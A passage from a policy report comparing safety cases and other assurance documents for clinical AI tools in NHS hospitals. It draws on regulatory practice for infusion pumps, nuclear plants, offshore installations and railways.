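The backlog makes this harder. An average trust has no deployment safety case for about 84 of its 107 tools. If each missing safety case took five days to write (an assumed and rather optimistic figure), the trust's officers would need about a year and a half to catch up, working on nothing else.

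Officers probably have even less time than the averages suggest, because they usually do the job alongside other duties. At 11 organisations, the officer was a senior leader, such as the chief nurse or an associate medical director. A senior leader can stop an unsafe project more easily than a junior officer can, but the researchers point out that senior leaders have the least time for detailed safety work.

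More officers would not be enough if they lacked the skills. Oskrochi and colleagues write that officers typically receive only 9 to 12 hours of instruction before they qualify, much of it in online modules they complete alone. A good officer also needs to understand the technology and have the confidence to challenge senior managers over a purchase or a launch date.

The follow-up attributes the missing safety cases to four causes: poor understanding of the standards, immature governance, ineffective assurance processes, and the practice of adding the safety officer's job to someone's existing role. The researchers think each problem makes the others worse. For example, if no officer has time to explain the standards, an organisation may never learn that it has misunderstood them.

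Written comments in the first study illustrate these causes. One organisation said that it did not ask for the manufacturer's report during procurement because suppliers "should provide this by default", and that it did not record whether they had. Such a hospital could easily miss a control that the manufacturer had transferred to it. Another organisation reviewed its old systems only after a serious incident or when they were developed further. The evidence on causes is weaker than the counts because the researchers had only short comments and did not interview anyone.

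### What an outsider would find

Roughly one in five of these deployments had a deployment safety case, and a hospital asked for one would still have to find it. In the follow-up, which covered 211 organisations and 14,848 tools (slightly different totals from the first study), 37 organisations claimed a legal exemption from answering. The most common ground was the cost and time of answering, usually because the organisation could not easily get at the information or had no central register. A few claimed exemptions meant for preventing crime or protecting health and safety, which the researchers took as a sign that these organisations did not understand clinical safety.

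Reviewers can't use a safety case that nobody can find. Without a register, a hospital's board can't tell which tools lack a safety case, and an inspector can't choose a fair sample to check for quality. If a manufacturer warned of a fault, a hospital with poor records might also need some time to find out whether it used the affected version.

In the first study, 36 organisations claimed exemptions. The researchers challenged these through internal review, and 13 organisations then answered at least some of the questions. Most patients would not know that they could challenge an exemption, and the researchers got only numbers, whereas an outside reviewer needs the documents themselves.

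The researchers have not released their combined dataset because it could damage the reputations of the organisations in it. They say that each organisation should have published its own reply, so another researcher could piece together much of the data. Withholding the dataset is understandable, since hospitals might otherwise be less willing to answer next time, but it means that patients can't simply look up their local hospital.

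Because the documents are missing for most digital tools in these organisations, nobody can yet test whether safety cases make outside review of those tools possible.

Oskrochi and colleagues want a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' reports, and a way for trusts to share their own assessments and warn each other about incidents. In the follow-up, they propose that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, should enforce the standards. Inspection would give hospital managers a reason to pay for safety officers' time. Inspectors would need to read some of the safety cases and ask how the hospital uses them, because counting documents alone would reward hospitals for filling in templates.

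### NHS England's review of the standards

NHS England was already reviewing both standards when the first study appeared. Between January and July 2025, it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. NHS England reports that all of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory and knew of no existing standard that could replace them. Their criticisms are more informative than their support, which is unsurprising because they work with the standards and some earn their living from them. They consistently said that current ways of securing compliance were insufficient, and called for better tracking, clearer consequences and closer links with inspection. They also wanted requirements to vary with risk, as they do for medical devices.

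Requirements that vary with risk could help with the backlog. An officer with three days a year for each tool might reasonably spend half a day on an appointment reminder and two weeks on software that reads biopsies. But someone has to classify each tool, and manufacturers and busy hospitals would both have a reason to choose a low-risk class.

A public consultation followed, from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It had 41 questions, mostly technical ones for people who already knew the standards. Among other things, NHS England asked whether:

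- the standards should continue to apply to medical devices;
- lower-risk products should have fewer requirements;
- the standards should still require a clinical safety officer;
- the safety documents need revision;
- the standards cover every phase of a product's life.

It offered several options for old systems. Hospitals could treat them like new ones but with more time, decide which standards apply according to risk, follow a separate set of requirements, or justify a system retrospectively as "proven in-use". The last option would be the cheapest. But the QRISK2 and breast screening faults show that a system can run for years without an obvious problem because nobody is looking for one, so hospitals should be careful with this option.

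NHS England could end up with detailed advice on AI and few new duties. It said that it would probably base any changes to the standards' specifications on the second of the questionnaire's three sections, but the question directly about AI was in the third. That question was only about whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology. The third section also contained the questions about old systems, oversight, and how far to inform or involve patients and the public. Respondents could still propose AI requirements in the second section, which had an open question about anything missing.

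The questionnaire has no question about a public register of safety cases. Respondents could suggest a register when answering the question about informing the public or the one about similar technology in several organisations. On compliance, the questionnaire lists possible support, including templates, training and product certification, but respondents could raise inspection and penalties only in answer to an open question.

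NHS England plans to publish a report on the responses, with its proposed approach to revising the standards. It says it could improve templates and guidance quickly, while other changes would take longer. If a future version uses the stricter duty to comply, that would make it clear that hospitals have to follow the standards, but it would not give their safety officers any more time.

### What the National Commission recommended

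The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new regulatory framework. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and made 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, the day before NHS England's consultation closed.

The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) includes a recommendation that anyone should be able to search easily for safety information about a particular AI medical device, including adverse incidents. This would be modelled on the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which let the public look up suspected side effects reported for a medicine.

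This would be a big improvement on what patients can find now, but incident numbers alone are hard to interpret. Ten reports about a tool that reads a million scans a year may be less worrying than two about a tool that reads a thousand. Under-reporting could also make the numbers misleadingly low. The search tool would be more useful if it showed roughly how often hospitals use each device and which risks its manufacturer already knows about.

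The Commission also wants regulators and manufacturers to monitor devices for as long as they are in use. HTN reports that the Commission recommended more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and new risks, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report problems to the MHRA. Manufacturers that broke the law could face fines. New AI models could go into use under close supervision before full authorisation, for example at healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. A hospital could use a good deployment safety case to show this.

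Under the Commission's "shared-responsibility model", manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would each have distinct duties. The Commission wants contracts to list each side's risk controls because frontline staff could otherwise be left fully responsible for a tool after it goes live, without the support they need. A contract could also help with transferred controls, because the hospital would have to read the list before signing.

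Healthcare providers would also share their risk controls and approaches to safe deployment, and in return get access to a repository of emerging practice. A hospital that copied another's check for blurred slides would still have to test it on its own scanners. The repository appears to be for healthcare providers, so outside researchers and patients might not be able to use it.

Neither the MHRA's announcement nor HTN's longer account mentions safety cases, DCB0129 or DCB0160, but several of the recommendations depend on information that belongs in a safety case. A hospital can't share its risk controls, or commit to them in a contract, until someone has identified them. Only about one tool in five has a deployment safety case, so many hospitals would have to identify their controls first.

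Some people who welcomed the report had similar doubts about capacity. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said "the real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI safely at the scale needed.

### How the government says it will act

The government accepted all the recommendations and, on 6 October 2026, set out initial next steps for each in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The early commitments mostly concern the regulation of devices. Patient Safety Learning reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and a 2027 consultation on which AI products count as medical devices and how to classify them. The government will also explore staged authorisation.

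Accepting a recommendation commits the government to little until the recommendation has a date and a budget. A full roadmap, due by spring 2027, will give timelines and responsibilities for all the recommendations, and should show who will build the public search tool and the repository, and when.

NHS England is revising the rules for hospitals' safety documents, while the MHRA is revising the regulation of devices. Unless the two coordinate, the same overworked hospital safety officer could have to list the risk controls separately for a contract, the deployment safety case and the repository. It would be better to let hospitals record the controls once, in the safety case, and reuse that record for the contract and the repository.

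## How safety cases compare with other ways of assuring medical AI

Most NHS organisations have no deployment safety case for most of their digital tools, and their clinical safety officers have little time to write more. Existing documents might provide some of the same assurance. For example, an AI tool that reads biopsies comes with a risk management file and regulatory documents, and the laboratory that uses it usually holds accreditation.

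These documents are easiest to compare on a single hazard, so this comparison uses the first one in the Paige safety case, in which the tool misses cancer on a slide. A reviewer would want to know whether a document records the controls against this hazard and gives reasons for relying on them. It also matters who can read the document, whether it covers the hospital's own set-up, and whether anyone updates it while the tool is in use.

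### The manufacturer's risk management file

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer defines what its device is for, looks for hazards, estimates each risk, adds controls and checks that they work. It then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable overall, and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale. The records of all this make up the risk management file, in which the manufacturer must be able to trace each hazard through every step.

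Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, work through the risk management process for an imaginary AI tool that looks for lung cancer on X-rays. The manufacturer would specify the types and stages of cancer, the users and their training, and the groups of patients in its tests. Measurement errors and over-reliance on the tool could lead to a false diagnosis. The manufacturer might control these risks by setting requirements for image quality, writing instructions for use and building in warnings. After launch, it would look for misuse and for new problems that the controls had caused.

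The manufacturer's risk file probably covers a missed cancer in more detail than a hospital's safety case ever will. Paige's hazard log was far longer than the hospital team's table. The law also requires manufacturers to keep managing risk for as long as the device is in use, whereas a hospital may never revisit its safety case.

The risk management file contains test results and the criteria for accepting them, but ISO 14971 doesn't require a connected argument for why those results are good enough. The file is also confidential, and it describes the product as the manufacturer expects hospitals to use it. If one laboratory's new scanner produces blurred slides, the file will cover this only if the manufacturer anticipated the problem or somebody reported it.

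Onitiu and colleagues think the process suits large language models poorly, because it starts from a fixed intended use and users can change the use by rewording a request. One GP might ask a model to look for lung cancer on an X-ray, and another to rule out a lung abscess. Onitiu and colleagues want manufacturers to start with the likely users, hazards and tasks, and work out the intended use from those. Safety cases have the same difficulty, since a claim means little without a defined context. But a hospital can define the context by allowing only certain requests, a restriction that the maker of a general tool may not want to impose.

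### What the US regulator publishes

The FDA authorised Paige's detection module in September 2021, and some of the evidence is public. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a copy of the official record, reports a test of the software alone on 728 slides from different patients. The software detected cancer in 94.5% of the 311 slides that contained it (95% confidence interval 91.4% to 96.6%) and missed about 17.

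In a separate study, the tool improved pathologists' detection of cancer on individual slides by 7.3% on average, according to the FDA, with no effect on their reading of benign slides. The study did not examine the effect on patients' final diagnoses. The FDA relied on two safeguards against wrong results: the tool only assists the pathologist, and the pathologist evaluates the slide.

An outsider can see from this record how often the tool missed cancer in a test and how uncertain that figure is. This is an important advantage over the Paige safety case, which only rates the probability as "low". Because the FDA publishes a record for each device it authorises, a buyer can also compare two products, although they will rarely have been through the same test. However, the record gives little reasoning. Both safeguards depend on pathologists noticing what the tool missed, and a hospital can't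 learn from the record whether its own pathologists do.

Many summaries contain much less. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 items, such as the source of the data and the model's accuracy. The average was 3.3 out of 17, and nearly half the summaries reported no clinical study. European products don't seem to do much better. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 CE-marked AI products for radiology. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible total, with a median of 29.1%. Neither study scored safety cases, and so few have been published for clinical AI that a fair comparison would be difficult.

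### European technical documentation

A tool that diagnoses cancer from biopsy slides falls under the European Union's regulation on in vitro diagnostics, a companion to its medical device regulation. The manufacturer must compile technical documentation covering the design, risk management, test results and plan for surveillance after sale. For all but the lowest-risk products, an independent certifier called a notified body examines the documentation or a sample of it.

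The EU's AI Act adds requirements on training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Manufacturers can put all the required documentation into one file, which should describe the tool more fully than anything else in this comparison. The public can't read that file, and hospitals normally receive only the instructions for use. However, the diagnostics regulation requires a public summary of safety and performance for cancer diagnostics, so European patients should eventually be able to read one for a tool like Paige's.

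Cancer diagnostics already on sale under the previous law have until 31 December 2028 to meet the new one, if their manufacturer applied to a notified body by 26 May 2026 and met some other conditions. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, applies its main requirements to AI in such devices from 2 August 2027. The "digital omnibus", which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify and delay parts of the Act, delays this to 2 August 2028. A manufacturer planning in December 2026 therefore has at least eight months, and probably twenty, before the Act's main requirements apply.

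The AI Act also requires hospitals that use a high-risk tool to follow its instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties partly overlap with a deployment safety case, but a hospital could meet them all without writing down why it believes its pathologists will catch a cancer the tool misses.

### Model cards, audits and trials

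A model card is a short, standard description of a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the format, with headings for the model's intended use, its training and test data, its limitations, and its performance in different groups and conditions. A card for a biopsy tool could show the share of cancers missed with each scanner and each stain. A hospital could use such cards to compare several tools in minutes. But a card describes the model, not the care around it, so it wouldn't normally mention a second pathologist or a focus check. Cards are also often voluntary, and can go out of date without anyone noticing.

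An audit involves more work. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers and clinicians can list the ways a tool might fail in a particular clinical setting and then look for those failures. They examine individual errors, compare groups of patients, and test the tool with deliberately difficult cases. In 2022, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays this way. The model was very accurate overall but made more mistakes on patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. Its cut-off also performed differently on X-rays from another hospital.

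The Paige team used guidewords to predict how the tool might fail, whereas auditors would have collected every slide on which it missed a cancer and looked for a pattern. If most of those slides were slightly blurred, they could find a problem that nobody had predicted. An audit is therefore a better way to find out what the tool actually gets wrong. But auditors don't have to explain why the hospital should accept the remaining errors, and their findings soon go out of date unless someone repeats the audit.

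Randomised trials are better still at measuring the effect on patients. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The researchers then counted "interval cancers", which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include many that the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That result is more convincing than any argument about radiologists' vigilance. But it applies to one tool used in one way, and a trial can't show another hospital that its software opens the right patient's results.

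### Laboratory accreditation

ISO 15189 is the international standard for the quality and competence of medical laboratories. An accredited laboratory must verify a method before using it on patients, check that staff are competent, monitor quality from day to day, compare its results with those of other laboratories, and manage risks to patients. In the UK, assessors from UKAS, the national accreditation body, regularly inspect the laboratory.

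The laboratory would test the AI tool on its own slides before relying on it, to guard against missed cancers, and routine checks of the laboratory's staining might reveal a problem later. Accreditation is therefore the main alternative to a deployment safety case for dealing with local conditions. Unlike DCB0160, it also involves visits from assessors, who can suspend a laboratory's accreditation.

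However, the records are organised by laboratory procedure rather than by tool. Someone who wanted to know why the hospital thinks the risk of missed cancers is under control might have to combine a verification report, training records and an IT change request. Anyone can look up which tests an accreditation covers, but usually not the verification results. A sensible hospital would reuse these results as evidence in its safety case. The Paige safety case has an unfilled place for this kind of evidence.

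### Why the FDA asked pump makers for safety cases

Regulators have already tried safety cases on a common medical device, the infusion pump, which delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with pumps, including injuries and deaths, according to its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in those years. Fourteen of the recalls were Class I, the most serious class, used when there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

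Some of the faults were simple. One pump occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two zeros, which could turn a 10 into a 100. Some screens didn't make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. The problems affected many manufacturers and types of pump, and the FDA concluded that dealing with them case by case had not worked.

These manufacturers already had many standards to follow. Wassyng, Singh and colleagues point out in *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?* that most of these govern how a company develops a device, and that a good process doesn't guarantee a good product. The FDA wanted manufacturers to make an explicit argument about the pump itself.

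The FDA issued draft guidance on pumps in April 2010 and the final version in December 2014. The guidance recommends that a manufacturer submit a "safety assurance case" (a manufacturer's safety case, in this report's terms) when it seeks clearance for a new or modified pump. Most pumps reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. In 2010 the FDA planned to make the draft a binding regulation, but the final guidance is formally optional.

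A pump manufacturer has to argue that it has dealt with the causes of four broad hazards: errors in delivery, the wrong therapy, contamination and physical injury. After several years of reviewing safety cases, the FDA advised manufacturers to include a separate argument that their hazard analysis is complete, and to justify the standard by which they judged each control acceptable. FDA reviewers compare the arguments with data from pumps already in use.

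The separate argument about completeness guards against hazards the team overlooked. For a biopsy tool, the manufacturer would have to explain why it believes it has found all the main reasons a cancer could be missed.

### What the makers submitted

The FDA said that the first safety cases for infusion pumps had "not been particularly successful", according to the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet (*Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says*, 2010). Richard Chapman, who headed the branch that reviewed pumps, also said that the need to prepare safety cases was slowing down submissions (The Gray Sheet, *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*). Industry speakers at an FDA workshop thought that stricter requirements might reduce recalls but could also delay safer pumps (The Gray Sheet, *FDA, Industry Discuss Regulatory Impacts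 Of Infusion Pump Safety Steps*).

An FDA pilot of safety cases for infusion pumps covered 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, a later FDA web page with the same title as the white paper, reports that the FDA cleared more pumps and manufacturers withdrew fewer submissions. Manufacturers took longer to answer the FDA's questions, but the FDA's review time did not change significantly. These results are encouraging, but the FDA gives no figures and doesn't describe the comparison. More clearances could mean that safety cases improved the applications, or that companies with weak applications held them back.

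Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2014) gives the FDA's and the manufacturers' widely different estimates of the work involved. The table adds the cost at the FDA's rate of $65 an hour, with a month counted as 160 hours.

| Source of the estimate | Time for one safety case | Cost at $65 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2010 | 56 hours | $3,640 |
| FDA, revised | 112 hours | $7,280 |
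| Commenter's figure for an experienced manufacturer | 560 hours | $36,400 |
| Survey of manufacturers, average | 12.83 months (about 2,050 hours) | About $133,000 |
| Survey of manufacturers, highest | 36 months (5,760 hours) | About $374,000 |

The FDA kept its estimate of 112 hours, or two hours for each of 56 hazards. It objected that the survey had not defined a month of work, and that the 560 hours included tasks manufacturers already had to do, such as gathering data from all parts of product development. Much of the effort went into finding and controlling hazards, which other rules already required. The survey was informal and came from an interested party, but two hours per hazard looks low for a document that is supposed to contain careful reasoning.

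Wassyng and colleagues criticised the quality of the real safety cases they had seen from industry. The most important fault was that manufacturers divided a large claim into smaller ones and attached evidence, but never explained why the smaller claims together proved the larger one. Many manufacturers seemed to have written the safety case after finishing the design, purely to convince the regulator. Each document also had its own structure, which makes it hard for reviewers to learn where flaws tend to be. Wassyng and colleagues could not cite examples because the documents were confidential, so readers cannot check how common these faults are.

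They also doubt that a safety case should consist mainly of a list of hazards and controls. They had heard of staff removing a protective cone from a radiation machine because they could not otherwise treat obese patients. This control failed because the machine didn't meet its users' needs. Pathologists might similarly stop using a focus check if it rejected too many slides for them to finish their work, and the tool would then miss cancers on blurred slides that the check was meant to catch.

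Their remedy is a template for each type of product, with the main argument and the standards of evidence agreed in advance. A template for biopsy tools could require every manufacturer to report missed cancers by scanner and stain. Safety cases would then be almost as easy to compare as model cards. The drawback, already seen in NHS organisations, is that busy people fill in templates without adapting them much.

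### What outsiders can learn from the pumps

The public can't read the pump makers' safety cases. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), the supporting statement for its cost estimate, says the cases get the same protection for trade secrets and confidential commercial information as the rest of a 510(k) submission. Even the industry's own manual, AAMI's *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019), uses a "strictly hypothetical" example.

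The public can see only part of the safety case for the Plum Duo, a hospital pump made by ICU Medical. The 11-page public summary that the FDA (2023) released when it cleared the pump states that ICU Medical submitted a safety assurance case and gives its three main claims: the company has identified and addressed the hazards, the design is reliable, and the design requirements are adequate and tested. The summary lists the tests but doesn't give the argument that connects them to the claims.

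In July 2025, ICU Medical warned hospitals that certain combinations of programming steps and alarms could make an infusion pump unresponsive. FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* classes this as the most serious type of recall, although nobody had reported an injury. ICU Medical may never have considered these combinations, or it may have considered them and relied on an inadequate test. Outsiders can't tell which mistake it made, though the two call for different remedies and other manufacturers could learn from either.

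It is also unclear whether safety cases made pumps safer. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, examined 70 of the most serious US recalls from 2001 to 2017 and found that component failure was the main direct cause. They set out to classify hazards and causes, not to test the effect of safety cases. Any effect would be hard to isolate because the FDA made other changes in the same period. For example, it began inspecting all 20 registered manufacturers in November 2011 and offered to check their software for errors.

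Serious faults can still occur after guidance has told manufacturers to consider the hazard. In March 2026, AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026) reported that another pump could show the wrong remaining battery capacity after long periods on battery power. The FDA's 2014 guidance had already listed a user not knowing the battery's capacity as a reason for an infusion to stop too soon.

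Infusion pumps are the closest medical precedent for clinical AI, but only for the manufacturer's safety case. The FDA counts the user, the network and the place of use as parts of the pump system, and it warns that nurses may bypass the dose limits if the hospital's settings don't suit the treatment. A manufacturer can foresee this problem in general, but it can't inspect the settings in every hospital. The FDA's experience is therefore little evidence of whether a deployment safety case would help a hospital find its own faults.

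### Does a safety case duplicate the risk file?

Manufacturers can reasonably complain that a safety case repeats much of the file the law already requires, which lists hazards, controls and test results. In MedTech Spectrum's *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms*, an engineer recalls having the same doubt when required to write a safety case for an infusion pump in 2017. The engineer came to value it because it explained why the device was safe and not just how the company had built it. However, the article doesn't mention any particular fault that the safety case revealed, so it offers one engineer's opinion more than evidence of a benefit.

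According to the FDA's supporting statement, a manufacturer that changes part of a device typically analyses the effect on that part, and a safety case for the whole device makes it more likely that someone will notice an effect elsewhere. Suppose a manufacturer adds a filter that rejects blurred slides. The risk of missed cancers would fall, but rejected slides need rescanning, so more results would arrive late. A safety case that covered both hazards should make this connection easier to see. A good risk file could also show it, but only if someone compared the entries for missed cancers and late results.

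About a fifth of the work on a safety case would be additional if the experienced manufacturer's estimate of 560 hours covers the whole job and the FDA's estimate of 112 hours covers only the part that other rules did not already require. That extra work seems worthwhile for a clear argument, but not for the kind of document that Wassyng and colleagues describe, which duplicates other work without making an argument.

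The objection about duplication is much weaker for a hospital, because no manufacturer's risk file covers the link that a trust's IT team builds between its records and the AI results. *Safety Cases for Medical Devices and Health IT* (Sujan, Koornneef and colleagues, 2013) discussed how to involve healthcare organisations in assuring safety, instead of leaving it to manufacturers. The closest overlap in a hospital is with the laboratory's accreditation record, which may already contain local test results.

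A deployment safety case could therefore be quite short. It could cite the manufacturer's file on the model and the laboratory's report verifying the model's performance on local slides. The hospital would need to explain only the local hazards and why it trusts the local controls. This would also suit overstretched safety officers.

NHS England has asked whether its standards should still apply to medical devices. On this evidence, it would lose less by relaxing the manufacturer's standard than by relaxing the hospital's. But the manufacturer's standard also entitles a hospital to see the clinical safety case report, which includes the list of transferred controls. If NHS England drops that standard for devices, it should give hospitals another way to get the list.

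### The documents side by side

The table shows what each source normally offers someone who is worried about a missed cancer.

| Source | Records controls? | Gives reasons? | Who can read it? | Covers the hospital's own set-up? | Updated in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment safety case | Yes | Yes, if the argument is explicit | The hospital and anyone it chooses | Yes | It should be, but often isn't |
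| ISO 14971 risk file | Yes, in detail | Partly | Manufacturer, certifiers and regulators | No | Yes, by the manufacturer |
| FDA public summary | Briefly | Very few | Anyone | No | Not routinely |
| EU technical documentation | Yes, in detail | Partly | Certifiers and authorities, with a public summary for some devices | No | Yes, by the manufacturer |
| Model card | Rarely | Very few | Usually anyone | No | If the developer chooses |
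| Algorithmic audit | Some | Yes, for the failures it examines | Whoever commissioned it, unless published | If auditors test the tool there | Only when repeated |
| Randomised trial | As part of the way of working | No, but it measures the result | Usually anyone | Only at the trial sites | No |
| ISO 15189 accreditation | Yes, across several records | Partly | The laboratory and its assessors | Yes, within the laboratory | Yes, with regular inspections |
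| Pump maker's safety assurance case | Yes | It should, but the argument may be missing | Manufacturer and FDA | No | The FDA recommends it |

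## How other industries review and update their safety cases

Infusion pump makers wrote their safety cases for a regulator that looked only at the product. In nuclear power, offshore oil and gas, and the railways, the company that runs the site or service has to make the safety case, so its position is closer to a hospital's. According to the Health Foundation, these industries adopted safety cases after inquiries into their failures showed that tracking outcomes and complying with standards had not been enough.

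| In Great Britain | Who writes the case | Who must accept it | Can the public read it? | Review interval | What the reviewer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The site's operator | The nuclear regulator, at set points such as a restart | Rarely, but the regulator publishes its assessments | Ten years, with shorter reviews in between | A restart, or the whole plant |
| Offshore oil and gas | The installation's owner or operator | The offshore regulator | Not normally | Five years at most | Operation without an accepted case |
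| Railways | The train or track operator | The rail regulator, which now issues a certificate instead | Not normally | Five years at most | The operator's services |
| AI tool in an NHS hospital | The hospital | The hospital's own management | Rarely | None fixed | The hospital's own use of the tool |

### Nuclear power

The conditions of a British nuclear site licence make the operator responsible for writing its safety case and keeping it up to date. *LC 15*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes three levels of review. Operators do short reviews every year or at each planned shutdown, a full review about every ten years, and an extra review after an incident. In the full review, they compare the plant with current standards for new plants and look for ageing equipment that could limit the plant's life.

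ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026) describes a short review. Sizewell B shuts down every 18 months for refuelling and inspection, and its operator, EDF, can't restart it without ONR's consent. Specialists in six fields checked the work in 2026. Refuelling changes the reactor core, so EDF writes a safety case for each new core, much as a hospital might for each new version of an AI model. ONR's fuel specialist found nothing novel in the latest safety case.

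During the shutdown, sensors suggested there was a loose object in a steam generator. EDF searched but found no object, no damage and no clear cause. It needed ONR's agreement to restart the reactor. EDF argued that the existing safety case still covered a restart, and gave the reactor's operators extra guidance for starting up. ONR accepted this and allowed the restart.

The ten-yearly review takes much more work. Jim Crawford of Sizewell B said it takes five years of planning and 200 people, according to Nuclear Engineering International. EDF submitted the station's third full review in January 2024 and made 337 recommendations in it, most of them minor. ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025) reports that 12 of 15 specialist assessments found the review adequate. The other three, on faults and on internal and external hazards, found that EDF had reviewed parts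 of the safety case too superficially or not at all. ONR sent an enforcement letter and told EDF to redo those parts. It let the reactor keep running because its inspectors saw no immediate danger.

ONR also found that EDF had not finished some significant improvements from the previous review, which ended in January 2015, although ONR's guidance normally allows two years. Even a wealthy operator with a full-time regulator can leave improvements unfinished for a decade.

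A safety case can keep a reactor shut. In 2018, inspections found more cracks in the graphite core of a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland than its safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut until August 2020, when the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepted a new safety case and let it run for a limited period. The number of cracks was a safety indicator with a limit that EDF, the operator, had set beforehand and ONR could enforce.

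ONR doesn't approve every decision. According to ONR's *Sizewell B 2055 lifetime extension* (2026), EDF needs no formal permission to extend the plant's life, but must always operate it under a valid safety case. The public can seldom read that safety case, but they can read ONR's assessments of it and, as ONR (2026) points out, ONR's site inspection records.

### A design change and what it achieved

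Reviews can also change a design before anyone builds it. When UK regulators assessed the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, its designers added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation in two areas that handle radioactive waste and fuel, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report commissioned by the Prime Minister (Fingleton, 2025). Fingleton calls the filters expensive and puts their benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

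If he means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the filters would reduce a person's yearly dose by 0.0001 millisieverts. A transatlantic flight delivers about 800 times as much. On the standard assumption that each millisievert adds 0.005% to the risk of a fatal cancer, the filters would prevent one death for every 200 million people who received the full benefit for a year.

Fingleton thinks operators and designers often add controls like this because it is easier than arguing with the regulator. Inspectors may then expect the next design to include the same control, so standards keep rising whether or not the risk does. He wants shorter safety cases that operators use themselves, instead of paperwork for regulatory approval. He also cites the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which saved about £94 million and nine months by successfully arguing for less stringent earthquake protection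 at a new facility.

Fingleton's job was to speed up nuclear projects, and he does not cite the evidence behind his case studies, so readers can't easily check them. The UK government is nevertheless moving towards his position, and is giving ONR a statutory objective to further the government's goals for growth, climate and national security. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers in September 2026 how they would speed up licensing.

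### Offshore oil and gas

The offshore regime was set up after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended that the operator or owner of every installation write a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. Nobody may operate an installation without an accepted safety case.

The company must then thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years. According to *Thorough Reviews*, guidance from the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the company must send HSE a summary within 28 days of finishing. HSE can order an earlier review if it suspects that the safety case no longer matches the installation. The review should be reasonably objective. For example, the team could include people who neither run the installation nor maintain its safety case. The team should also consult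 the workers' safety representatives. If a company makes a major change between reviews, HSE assesses only the parts of the safety case that cover that change.

New regulations in 2015 required companies to update the safety cases for their offshore installations. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), an evidence review for HSE, reports that companies spent about £43 million on 320 installations, or £134,000 each. The regulator charged another £2.6 million to assess the changes, or about £8,000 per installation. Companies also said that safety cases kept growing, which made them harder to use.

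### Railways

British railways once had a similar regime but have since replaced it. From 1994, each train operator wrote a safety case, and Railtrack, which owned the track, decided whether to accept it. Railtrack therefore had to judge the safety of its own customers. After a collision at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people in 1999, the government gave HSE the job of accepting safety cases.

In 2006, new regulations replaced these safety cases with certificates for train operators and authorisations for companies that run the track. The regulator, now the Office of Rail and Road, examines how a company manages safety before issuing either document, which lasts up to five years. It can revoke them, and its inspectors can stop a dangerous activity at once.

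Engineers write safety cases for equipment such as railway signalling. A company that plans a significant technical change must also appoint an independent body to assess how it has managed the risks. To decide whether a change is significant, the company considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether it could monitor and reverse the change. It must also consider recent smaller changes together. A similar rule would help a hospital whose AI tool gets slightly worse with each of several updates.

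### Self-driving vehicles and general-purpose AI

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, ties claims in the safety case to "safety performance indicators" measured on the road. A company might claim that its cars leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of space when overtaking. It would then count how often they pass closer than that, and too many such passes would disprove the claim even if no car had hit anyone. The standard expects an independent assessor to examine the safety case but lets the company choose its own thresholds.

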